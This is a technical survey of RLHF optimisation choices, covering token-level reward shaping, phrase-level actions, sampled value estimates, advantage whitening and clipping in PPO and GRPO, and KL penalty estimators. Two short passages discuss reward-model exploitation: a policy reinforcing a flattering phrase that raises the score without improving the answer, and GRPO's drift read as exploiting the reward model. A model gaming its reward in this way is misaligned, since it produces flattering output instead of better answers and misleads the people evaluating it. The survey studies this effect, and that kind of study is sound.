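Chan and colleagues argue that their method is potential-based reward shaping, where the potential is the score times the sum of the attention weights so far. But the score and the weights depend on how the answer ends, so the same partial answer can have many different potentials. The proof works if the partial answer determines the ending, as it does when the policy always picks the most probable token. PPO samples its tokens, so this condition doesn't hold.

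The rewards still add up to the original score, so the best answer remains the best. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. If a late token raises the score, part of the increase goes to earlier tokens, and the late token gets no credit for that part.

Spreading the score evenly over a response's tokens can make training favour a lower-scoring response. Suppose the policy can stop at token 100 and score 2, or continue to token 200 and score 1. If it stops, the end token's return is 2/100 = 0.02. If it continues, token 100 and the 100 tokens after it each receive 1/200, so token 100's return is 0.505, and training favours continuing. Subtracting 5 from both scores changes the returns to −0.03 for stopping and −2.02 for continuing, and training favours stopping. The choice that training favours therefore depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

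A token's reward avoids this problem if it depends only on the text up to and including that token. But if such rewards change an answer's total reward, they can change which answer earns the most. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes how a model that reasons step by step and earns the sum of its steps' scores can collect reward from safe steps that don't help solve the problem. A method called PURE instead values a partial solution by its worst future step, so good steps can't make up for a bad one.

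### Token rewards from a preference-trained policy

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtained token rewards that depend only on the text so far. They first train a separate policy with DPO. During PPO, each token then earns

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

in addition to the usual KL penalty, and the last token also receives an ordinary reward model's score. With $\beta_1=0.1$, a token to which the DPO policy gives twice the reference model's probability earns 0.069, and one to which it gives a quarter of that probability loses 0.139. These rewards can be negative, unlike attention weights.

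The idea comes from a property of the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal when there is a KL penalty of strength β. With $V^*$ as its value, including future penalties, this policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the original reward with $V^*$ as the shaping potential. It measures how much the token changes the best achievable outcome. If DPO found the optimal policy exactly, its probabilities would therefore contain each token's credit, even though it learned from comparisons of whole answers. In practice, DPO only approximates this policy.

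Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and tested it on two sets of chat prompts, where a language model compares each answer with another model's. These are win rates, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

| Rewards during PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, score at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| DPO rewards, all at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
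| DPO rewards, at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| DPO rewards, at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| DPO rewards at every token, total removed at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The three middle rows use the same total reward and differ only in when it arrives. Moving it from the end to the individual tokens raised the score by 5.9 points on one test and 7.2 on the other. In the last row, the researchers subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward. That leaves the reward model's score as the total and makes the DPO rewards pure potential-based shaping. The results hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from the timing of the rewards rather than the change of objective.

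This is the best evidence that token-level rewards help when training with a reward model. The lead over ordinary PPO is harder to interpret, because the ordinary PPO run used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and the other runs used a 1-billion-parameter one. Since potential-based shaping only corrects the critic, a more accurate critic or a higher λ might have produced some of the same gain.

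*DPO Meets PPO* also reports that the method matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. *RED* (2024) redistributed a reward model's score to the tokens and also found improvements, with both PPO and RLOO and on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to Zhang, RED estimates each token's contribution from the reward model's internal representations.

### Phrases as single actions

Training can also reduce the number of decisions that need credit by treating several tokens as one decision. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups tokens into macro actions. The policy still writes one token at a time, but PPO computes one advantage and one probability ratio for each group. Fixed-length groups gave the highest reward, but groups based on grammar or on how predictable the text was also beat ordinary PPO.

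Chai and colleagues trained Gemma models on summaries, dialogue and questions. The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts.

| Task | PPO, 2B | Phrases, 2B | PPO, 7B | Phrases, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue (HH) | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Questions (WebGPT) | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Chai and colleagues describe the first gain as 68%, but percentages mean little on a reward scale with an arbitrary zero. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.57 corresponds to a 64% chance of being preferred, and the leads on dialogue correspond to about 55%. Human judges preferred the new summaries 74% of the time for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one. On dialogue the figures were 52% and 56%, which is consistent with a tie, since each comparison used only 50 prompts. Training also reached ordinary PPO's final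 reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

Better credit assignment is one explanation, but grouping tokens into phrases also changes how λ and clipping work. λ applies once per phrase instead of once per token. A 50-token summary in groups of five has only ten steps, so at λ = 0.95 the score reaches the first phrase with a weight of 0.63, compared with 0.08 for the first token in ordinary PPO. A per-token λ of about 0.99 would have much the same effect, so a PPO run with that setting would be the natural control. Clipping applies to the phrase's ratio, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. If five tokens each become 5% more likely, the phrase's ratio is 1.28, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2 even though each token's ratio is only 1.05.

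The best group size depended on the task and the measure. On summaries, treating the entire answer as one action gave the highest reward, but GPT-4 rated the summaries from groups of five highest. On dialogue, groups of ten did best.

### Sentences or tokens?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue in *S2T-RLHF* (2026) that finer credit can make training worse. People judge claims, tone and refusals, which take at least a sentence to express, and a noisy score for the whole answer gives little information about single tokens. Dividing that score too finely may turn the reward model's errors into strong signals for arbitrary words.

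Chen and colleagues' method replaces each sentence with alternative versions, records how the reward model's score changes, and divides the score among the sentences accordingly. A formula from bargaining theory prevents a few sentences from receiving nearly all of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HH with PPO and compared their method with several others. One was SCAR, which uses Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

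| The full method against | GPT-4o-mini: wins, losses | Another reward model: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 53.0%, 36.5% | 51.1%, 39.5% |
| Attention weights | 51.5%, 38.0% | 48.7%, 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1%, 43.1% | 45.8%, 44.1% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5%, 35.4% | 49.5%, 44.6% |
| Token shares only | 48.6%, 41.6% | 52.2%, 43.5% |

The full method won every comparison, though only narrowly against SCAR. The evidence for preferring sentences to tokens is weaker. The judges disagree about which of the two partial versions came closer to the full one, and token shares alone reached a higher final training reward than sentence shares alone. The advantage of sentence shares was that they were less likely to destabilize early training at high learning rates.

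### Sampling fresh continuations

Researchers use the average reward of fresh continuations to check critics, but it can also replace the critic during training. *VinePPO* does this for mathematics problems with checkable answers. It splits each solution into steps, samples $K$ continuations from the start of each step, and uses their average reward as the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and all its tokens share that advantage. *VinePPO* uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

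The estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations per state, $K$, but a small $K$ makes it noisy. If the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a step, the estimated advantage has a standard deviation of 0.71 with $K = 1$ and 0.24 with $K = 9$. The final reward minus a perfect baseline has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is less noisy than an estimate from one continuation per state. The researchers used $K = 9$ by default, and accuracy rose as they increased $K$ from one to three to nine.

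They also tested PPO's critic against the average reward from 256 continuations, using the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. It also became less accurate later in the solution, where the text is less like its training data. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, probably because it had learned which problems are hard.

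VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets of problems and with both models. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. It also saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser take up.

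Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. This supports giving each step separate credit, since a shared advantage mostly reinforces or discourages steps that made little or no difference. It also means that many of the continuations are used to measure differences of about zero.

Long reasoning would require generating much more text. For a solution with ten equal steps, generating nine continuations per step adds about as much text as 50 full solutions. Later methods reduce this amount by valuing longer segments or by letting answers branch from a shared opening. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, includes 56 core methods, 35 for agents and 21 for reasoning, so recent research has largely moved away from ordinary chat answers.

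The method doesn't require a checkable answer, because a reward model could score the continuations. For a 300-token reply, there might be enough compute to sample and score continuations at a few sentence boundaries. The averages would then accurately estimate the reward model's score, including its mistakes.

### If only whole answers have scores

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for treating an answer as one action, partly because reward models score only complete answers. Human comparisons can't determine a reward for each token. If a two-token answer scores 3, token rewards of 3 and 0 fit the comparisons as well as 0 and 3.

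Advantages, by contrast, have definite values even if every reward arrives at the end, as in the example about Australia's capital. The practical question is whether anyone can estimate them accurately enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Theory can overstate the benefit of token rewards. Zhong and colleagues prove that these rewards can greatly reduce the number of answers a learner must try. In their example, which has two possible tokens and three positions, the learner needs at most four tries instead of eight. But the proof assumes that the learner can observe correct token rewards, which human comparisons don't supply.

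Some researchers have returned to whole-answer credit even for reasoning. *TPPO* describes SPPO, a 2026 method that treats the entire solution as one action and uses a critic only to predict a single value, to avoid unstable token-level credit. SPPO and the summaries for which one action per answer gave the highest reward suggest that a shared advantage is a reasonable starting point for short answers.

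More precise credit may also help the policy exploit a reward model's mistakes. If a flattering phrase raises the score without improving the answer, a shared advantage reinforces it only slowly, along with everything else in the answer, while accurate token-level credit would reinforce mainly that phrase. Chan and colleagues raise this concern but saw no extra overfitting to the reward model in their runs, though they say they did not explore it fully.

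## What do normalising and clipping the advantage do?

Normalising rescales the advantages to a standard spread, and clipping caps extreme values. Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number mainly changes the size of the update. GRPO uses a different divisor for each prompt, which also changes how much the prompts count relative to one another. With a reward model, a gap of 0.015 points between two answers to one prompt can then change the policy as much as a gap of 1.5 points between two answers to another.

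### Four places where the numbers change

The code behind Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments rescales numbers at three stages and limits them at a fourth. Huang and colleagues documented each step in a 2023 blog post and reproduced the code's learning curves almost exactly. In the table, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current minibatch, the part of a batch used for one gradient step.

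| Quantity | What the code computes | Mean afterwards | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | $g\,r+b$ | 0 on the starting model's answers | Before PPO |
| Per-token reward | $(r_t-m)/s+m$ | Unchanged | Every minibatch |
| Advantage | $(\hat A_t-m)/s$ | 0 | Every minibatch |
| Critic's prediction, in its loss | $\text{clip}(\hat V,\,\hat V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\,\hat V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)$ | Not set | Every minibatch |

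For the first row, the pre-trained model writes answers and the reward model scores them. If those scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the code sets $g=1/\sigma$ and $b=-\mu/\sigma$. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, a score of 6.5 becomes 1. Both $g$ and $b$ stay fixed during PPO, so the gaps between answers keep their relative sizes. Rescaling does change the balance between the scores and the KL penalty. In this example, it makes the penalty 2.5 times stronger relative to the scores at the same β.

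The operations in the second and third rows are both called whitening, but the code adds the mean back for rewards and not for advantages. It whitens the rewards before computing the advantages, so the critic learns to predict returns computed from whitened rewards. The scale of these returns depends on $s$, so the critic's targets can change even when the scores stay the same.

### Whitening the rewards can put a price on length

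Keeping the mean sounds harmless, but it doesn't leave the rewards in proportion. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m=\frac{r_t-m(1-s)}{s}.$$

Before dividing by $s$, the code in effect subtracts $m(1-s)$ from every token's reward, including those that were zero. Suppose answers average 50 tokens, their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and there is no KL penalty. The mean per-token reward $m$ is then 0.02 and the standard deviation $s$ is about 0.2, so the code subtracts about 0.016 points of the original score for each token. An answer that is 62 tokens longer than another therefore has to score about one point higher to get the same total reward.

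If the same scores averaged −1 instead, each extra token would add 0.016 points. Whether whitening favours short or long answers therefore depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. The 2019 code avoided this problem because it sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the stylistic tasks), so every answer received the same total adjustment. When answers differ in length, dividing by $s$ without subtracting anything would be safer.

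### Whitening the advantages mostly changes the step size

Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't have the same effect as subtracting one from every reward, because the amounts subtracted from advantages don't add up along the answer. The constant acts as a baseline, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged, except for a small effect because the mean includes each answer's own advantages.

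Whitening can still flip the sign of a token's advantage in a particular update. Suppose the critic underrates two answers, so that every token has an advantage of 0.2 in a 50-token answer and 1 in a 150-token answer. The mean over all 200 tokens is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.35. After whitening, the short answer's tokens get −1.73 and the long answer's get +0.58. PPO then makes the short answer less likely, although it did better than the critic predicted. Over many batches these flips cancel, and subtracting the mean reduces noise by removing an error common to all the critic's predictions.

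Dividing by $s$ acts as an adaptive step size. If the advantages shrink tenfold as the policy improves, whitening restores them to their old size, even if most of what remains is noise. With plain gradient ascent, this makes the step ten times larger than it would be without whitening. AdamW, the usual optimiser, already divides the gradient by a running average of its size, so multiplying the advantages by the same factor in every batch barely changes the step. Whitening still stops a batch with unusually large advantages from outweighing the others, and it changes the weight of the policy term relative to other terms in the loss, such as an entropy bonus.

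The optimiser also rescales gradients, and small differences in how it does this can have a surprisingly large effect. Huang and colleagues found that PyTorch and TensorFlow place a small constant differently in Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW builds. In the first two epochs, the largest probability ratio reached 1.81 with PyTorch's version, compared with 1.23 with the original code, and PPO clipped the ratio 4.4 times as often. The effect was greater in larger models.

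*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu and colleagues, provides evidence from preference training for normalising advantages. The evidence concerns PPO with a critic and doesn't settle whether to divide advantages by each prompt's own standard deviation.

### Clipping can reverse a preference

An implementation can also clip scores or advantages to a fixed range, as PPO-max does with scores. This is separate from PPO's clipping of the probability ratio.

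Unlike whitening over a batch, clipping an advantage can bias the gradient. Suppose two openings are equally likely. The first leads to an advantage of +1 in 90% of answers and −12 in the other 10%, an average of −0.3. The second always leads to +0.3. If the program clips advantages at ±5, the first opening's average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, and training favours it despite its occasional very bad answers. A wide limit rarely has this effect and still protects the run from an outlier score, but a tight limit understates the failures that human labellers might care about most.

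### A gap of 0.015 can count as much as a gap of 1.5

The table shows the advantages under three rules for an example batch of eight answers. Four come from the earlier GRPO example and score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The other four answer another prompt and score 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005.

| Rule | Widely spread scores | Nearly equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group mean | 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.01, 0, −0.005, −0.005 |
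| Then divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Or divide by the batch's standard deviation | 2.31, 0, −1.15, −1.15 | 0.023, 0, −0.012, −0.012 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 1.5 between the first prompt's best and worst answers means a labeller would prefer the best one 82% of the time. The second prompt's gap of 0.015 corresponds to 50.4%, which is almost even, and the gap may only reflect error in the reward model. Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes this difference in size between the two gaps. Programs often add a constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the divisor to prevent division by zero, but it is too small to have much effect when the standard deviation is 0.006.

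The division also limits how much an exceptional answer can gain, because that answer inflates the standard deviation. In a group of four, scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the best answer an advantage of 1.73, and so do scores of 100, 0, 0 and 0. No answer in a group of four can get more than that. (These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, PyTorch's default, would turn 1.63 into 1.41.)

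Rewards of 0 or 1 limit how unevenly dividing by the standard deviation can weight prompts. Wei and colleagues point out that a group of up to 16 responses with mixed results has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division makes one such prompt count at most about twice as much as another. Graded scores have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero.

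Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with and without division by the group's standard deviation on simulated control tasks. On the pole task with 25 actions, the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile of group standard deviations rose from 22 to 657 during training, and GRPO with the division fell behind GRPO without it. With 5 actions the ratio reached 300,000, but the task was so easy that the division did no harm. On the runner task, the ratio stayed around 3 or below and the two versions did equally well. A reward model's scores could behave like either task, so it would be worth logging each group's standard deviation before deciding whether to divide by it.

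### The Dr. GRPO critique

The best-known objection to dividing by the standard deviation comes from work on tasks with checkable answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division causes a difficulty bias. When the policy almost always or almost never solves a question, the standard deviation of the rewards is small, so dividing by it increases the advantages more than it does for a question of medium difficulty. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group mean.

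Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of this effect for rewards of 0 or 1. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

GRPO's update is σ times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers, and Dr. GRPO's is σ² times the same difference. With eight answers, σ is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. If the gradient differences are equally large, GRPO's update is 1.5 times as large for the question with four correct answers as for the harder question with one, and Dr. GRPO's is 2.3 times as large.

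With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of each question's success rate $p$, whereas GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Under GRPO's objective, raising one question's success rate from 5% to 10% counts 1.9 times as much as raising another's from 50% to 55%. A developer may want this weighting. "Bias" here means a departure from maximising average accuracy.

Dr. GRPO's second change is to remove GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its number of tokens $T$. That division has the same effect on the policy as replacing the answer's advantage $A$ with $A/T$. It favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, since an advantage of −1 becomes −1/100 for a 100-token answer but only −1/200 for a 200-token one. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five open-source PPO implementations. It would affect a reward model's scores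 in the same way. It also interferes with whitening, because subtracting a constant from every advantage no longer leaves the expected gradient unchanged once the result is divided by each answer's length.

In an experiment comparing Dr. GRPO with GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. With Dr. GRPO, answers did not keep growing once the reward had levelled off, and wrong answers were much shorter than with GRPO. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by $T$ and the division by the standard deviation. The change in length most likely comes from removing the division by $T$, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

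### Why some researchers keep the division

One defence of dividing by the standard deviation is that it helps with hard questions. Bay and Yearick compared GRPO, which does this, with Dr. GRPO, which does not, on 6,000 simulated questions with starting success rates taken from a real mathematics dataset. On the hardest quarter, GRPO raised the average success rate to 99%, against 88% for Dr. GRPO. Each question had its own policy with a single parameter, so learning one question could not interfere with learning another, as it can in a language model. At the same learning rate, GRPO also takes steps at least twice as large, which may explain part of its lead.

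*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) justifies dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards as an adaptive step size for that question. Curvature describes how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move, and a smaller curvature makes a larger step safe. The paper proves that a question's curvature has an upper limit that falls as the variance of its rewards falls, so the division takes larger steps where the objective is flatter. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between questions. Even under these assumptions, GRPO gets the better convergence guarantee only if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation for a question that the policy solves 20% or 80% of the time.

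Their experiments on mathematics problems partly support the division. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each question's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. The gain appeared midway through training, when the questions' variances had become more unequal. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

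Neither defence applies easily to a reward model. When a checker marks one answer in eight correct, the standard deviation is small because success is rare, and that success is probably genuine. But eight answers that get almost the same score from a reward model may be equally good, in which case the small differences in score are errors. The curvature argument doesn't account for such errors because it assumes that the gradient, and therefore the reward, is exact.

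The division also doesn't correct the error that comes from leaving out some groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, since the others contribute nothing to training. On a question with a 5% success rate, a single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 before the division, when its true advantage is 0.95. After the division it gets 2.65 instead of 4.36, which is still too low. With a reward model, this error should be small, because graded scores rarely tie and so hardly any groups drop out.

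### One divisor for the whole batch

REINFORCE++, the method from Hu and colleagues, keeps a common scale by using the mean and standard deviation of all advantages in the batch:

$$\hat A^{\text{norm}}=\frac{\hat A-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(\hat A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(\hat A)}.$$

With a thousand or more answers, one unusual answer hardly changes the divisor. Hu and colleagues also prove that dividing by a group's standard deviation gives a biased advantage. Their test is stricter than necessary, because it requires the normalised advantage to equal the original one on average, and even division by a fixed constant would fail that. But the proof usefully shows that a group's divisor depends on the answer being scored, which is why large advantages shrink more than small ones.

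The basic version of REINFORCE++ can't remove a reward model's offsets for individual prompts. In the cooking and legal example, whitening the scores 10, 11, −3 and −2 together gives 0.92, 1.07, −1.07 and −0.92, so the worse cooking answer still gets a large positive weight. A second version subtracts each prompt's average first and then divides by the batch's standard deviation, which gives −1 for the worse answer and +1 for the better one on both prompts.

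### Comparisons on checkable answers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested such choices separately in one codebase. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight answers to each. Omitting the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective when the rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy problems where nearly every answer is correct. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as the second version of REINFORCE++ does. Combined with a loss that weights all tokens equally, this method outperformed GRPO.

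Other results suggest that the choice often matters little. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared normalising over a minibatch, over each group and not at all. Neither test performance nor the growth in answer length differed significantly. According to Hu and colleagues, ScaleRL, a much larger study, found normalising over the batch only "slightly superior" to normalising over each prompt.

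Comparisons like these can mix the effect of weighting prompts differently with the effect of changing the step size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks advantages by a factor of up to nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. AdamW cancels most of the shrinkage that all prompts share, but a run with a different optimiser or a fixed KL term in the loss would need retuning.

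The differences look larger in Hu and colleagues' own results. After training on just 30 problems from AIME 2024, GRPO solved 95% of them but none from AIME 2025. REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the 2024 problems and 2.5% of the 2025 ones, though 2.5% of a 30-problem test is less than one problem. On mathematics problems that the model could use Python to solve, the second version averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. It also used a different KL term from GRPO's, so the divisor may not explain the whole difference.

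### The test with a reward model

Hu and colleagues' experiment with a reward model is the most relevant to preference training. REINFORCE++ with one answer per prompt and GRPO with four answers per prompt performed equally well on difficult chat questions. GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the policy has drifted, both rose quickly. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily and drifted much less. Its answers were also slightly shorter, at 832 tokens compared with 860 for GRPO.

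Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's drift as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. Amplifying tiny score differences could cause such exploitation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the divisor. The two methods also differed in the number of answers per prompt and in where they applied the KL penalty, which could affect drift directly. Even if GRPO was exploiting the reward model, it did no worse on the chat questions.

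A cleaner test would keep four answers per prompt and the same KL penalty, and change only the divisor. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation seems the most sensible setting to try first, because it removes each prompt's offset but keeps a gap of 1.5 points a hundred times larger than a gap of 0.015.

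## What do the KL penalty and the entropy bonus change?

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus both keep the policy from putting too much probability on one next token. An entropy bonus favours any spread of probability, even over words that make no sense in context, while a KL penalty favours a spread over text that is likely under the reference model. The KL penalty is therefore safer for a language model, but its effect depends on where the program adds it and which formula estimates it. One popular combination of placement and formula pulls the policy towards an unintended target.

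### A KL penalty contains an entropy bonus

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For the next token after the text $s$, it is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own choices. Writing that logarithm as a difference gives

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

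which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. A KL penalty of strength β is therefore an entropy bonus of strength β plus a reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ for each token. This reward is zero at best. It is −0.69β for a token with a reference probability of one half, and −13.8β for a one-in-a-million token.

Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The policy's entropy is 0.500, and the average log-probability under the reference model is −0.693. The two add up to −0.193, and the KL divergence is the negative of that sum, 0.193.

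The policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In the example of Australia's capital, suppose the reference model writes "Canberra" (score 3) with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" (score −2) with probability 0.4. The best policy then writes "Canberra" 80% of the time if β is 5 and 99.6% if β is 1.

### A penalty in the reward reaches earlier tokens

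PPO usually includes the KL penalty in each token's reward. The program then treats the penalty as a constant, and each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, so the program differentiates the KL estimate and adds the result to the policy gradient, and the penalty never enters the advantage.

Whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss matters when an early word commits the answer to text that is unlikely under the reference model. Suppose an opening word leads to 50 more tokens that each incur a penalty of 0.02. If the penalty is in the reward and λ is 1, the full penalty of 1 counts against the opening word. With λ = 0.95, only 0.35 of it counts directly, and the rest depends on the critic. If the penalty is in the loss, only the opening word's own penalty counts against it.

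Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the correct gradient for a whole answer as the average of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{u=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_u\mid s_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_u\mid s_u)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

A token-by-token loss omits the terms with $u>t$, so it gives only part of this gradient even if it handles each token's own penalty correctly.

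Clipping and whitening directly affect the KL penalty when it is in the reward, but not when it is a separate term in the loss. A penalty in the reward becomes part of the advantage, so when clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the penalty's contribution too, and whitening the advantages rescales the penalty along with the score.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Programs usually estimate the KL divergence from the sampled token alone. Schulman described three ways to do this in a blog post. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, they are

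$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

The first, k1, equals the exact divergence on average but can be negative for a single token. The average of k3 is also exact, because $w$ averages 1 over the policy's choices, and k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. The average of k2 is slightly off, but it is close to the exact divergence when the two models are similar.

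An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second.

The table continues the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The gradients are with respect to the more likely token's logit, and the correct value is 0.222. A positive gradient means that the penalty lowers this token's probability towards the reference model's 0.5.

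| Estimator | Value, likely token | Value, unlikely token | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Tang and Munos derive the general results for the loss on fresh samples:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_1]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_2]=\nabla\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_3]=\nabla\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

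The derivative of k1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages zero for the same reason that a baseline does, so k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty at all. Differentiating k2 gives the intended gradient, although k2 is the only one of the three with a biased average. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. (The names are confusing here, because "reverse KL" means the swapped version in Tang and Munos's paper and the intended one in many others.)

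The last column shows that only k1 works in the reward. Because k3 is never negative, it penalizes the unlikely token more than the likely one, although the policy already writes the unlikely token too rarely. In this example, training would make that token even rarer and push the policy away from the reference model. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222, the correct value. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that this holds in general, up to a constant factor.

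These results assume that the current policy generated the samples, which is no longer true after the first gradient step on a batch. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2's gradient then becomes biased too, though generally less so than those of the other two. Its remedy for fresh samples is to combine the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

With rewards in the objective, the swapped divergence leads to a different policy. In the example about Australia's capital with β = 1, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.4% under the intended penalty and 7% under the swapped one. Under the intended penalty, an answer's probability falls exponentially as its score falls. Under the swapped penalty, the probability is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\nu-r(y))$, with $\nu$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1, so it falls much more slowly.

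### How much the choice matters in training

Tang and Munos found little difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient when the policy stayed close to the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, and both methods gained about the same reward for a given amount of drift from the reference model. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted furthest for the same reward.

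The difference was clear in a second experiment, where the two models started far apart. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence, with no other reward. Using k3 in the loss hardly reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and including the effects on later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah and colleagues tested all four ways of putting k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. They suggest that the collapse comes from high bias and variance. In the two-token example, the bias is large enough to reverse the penalty.

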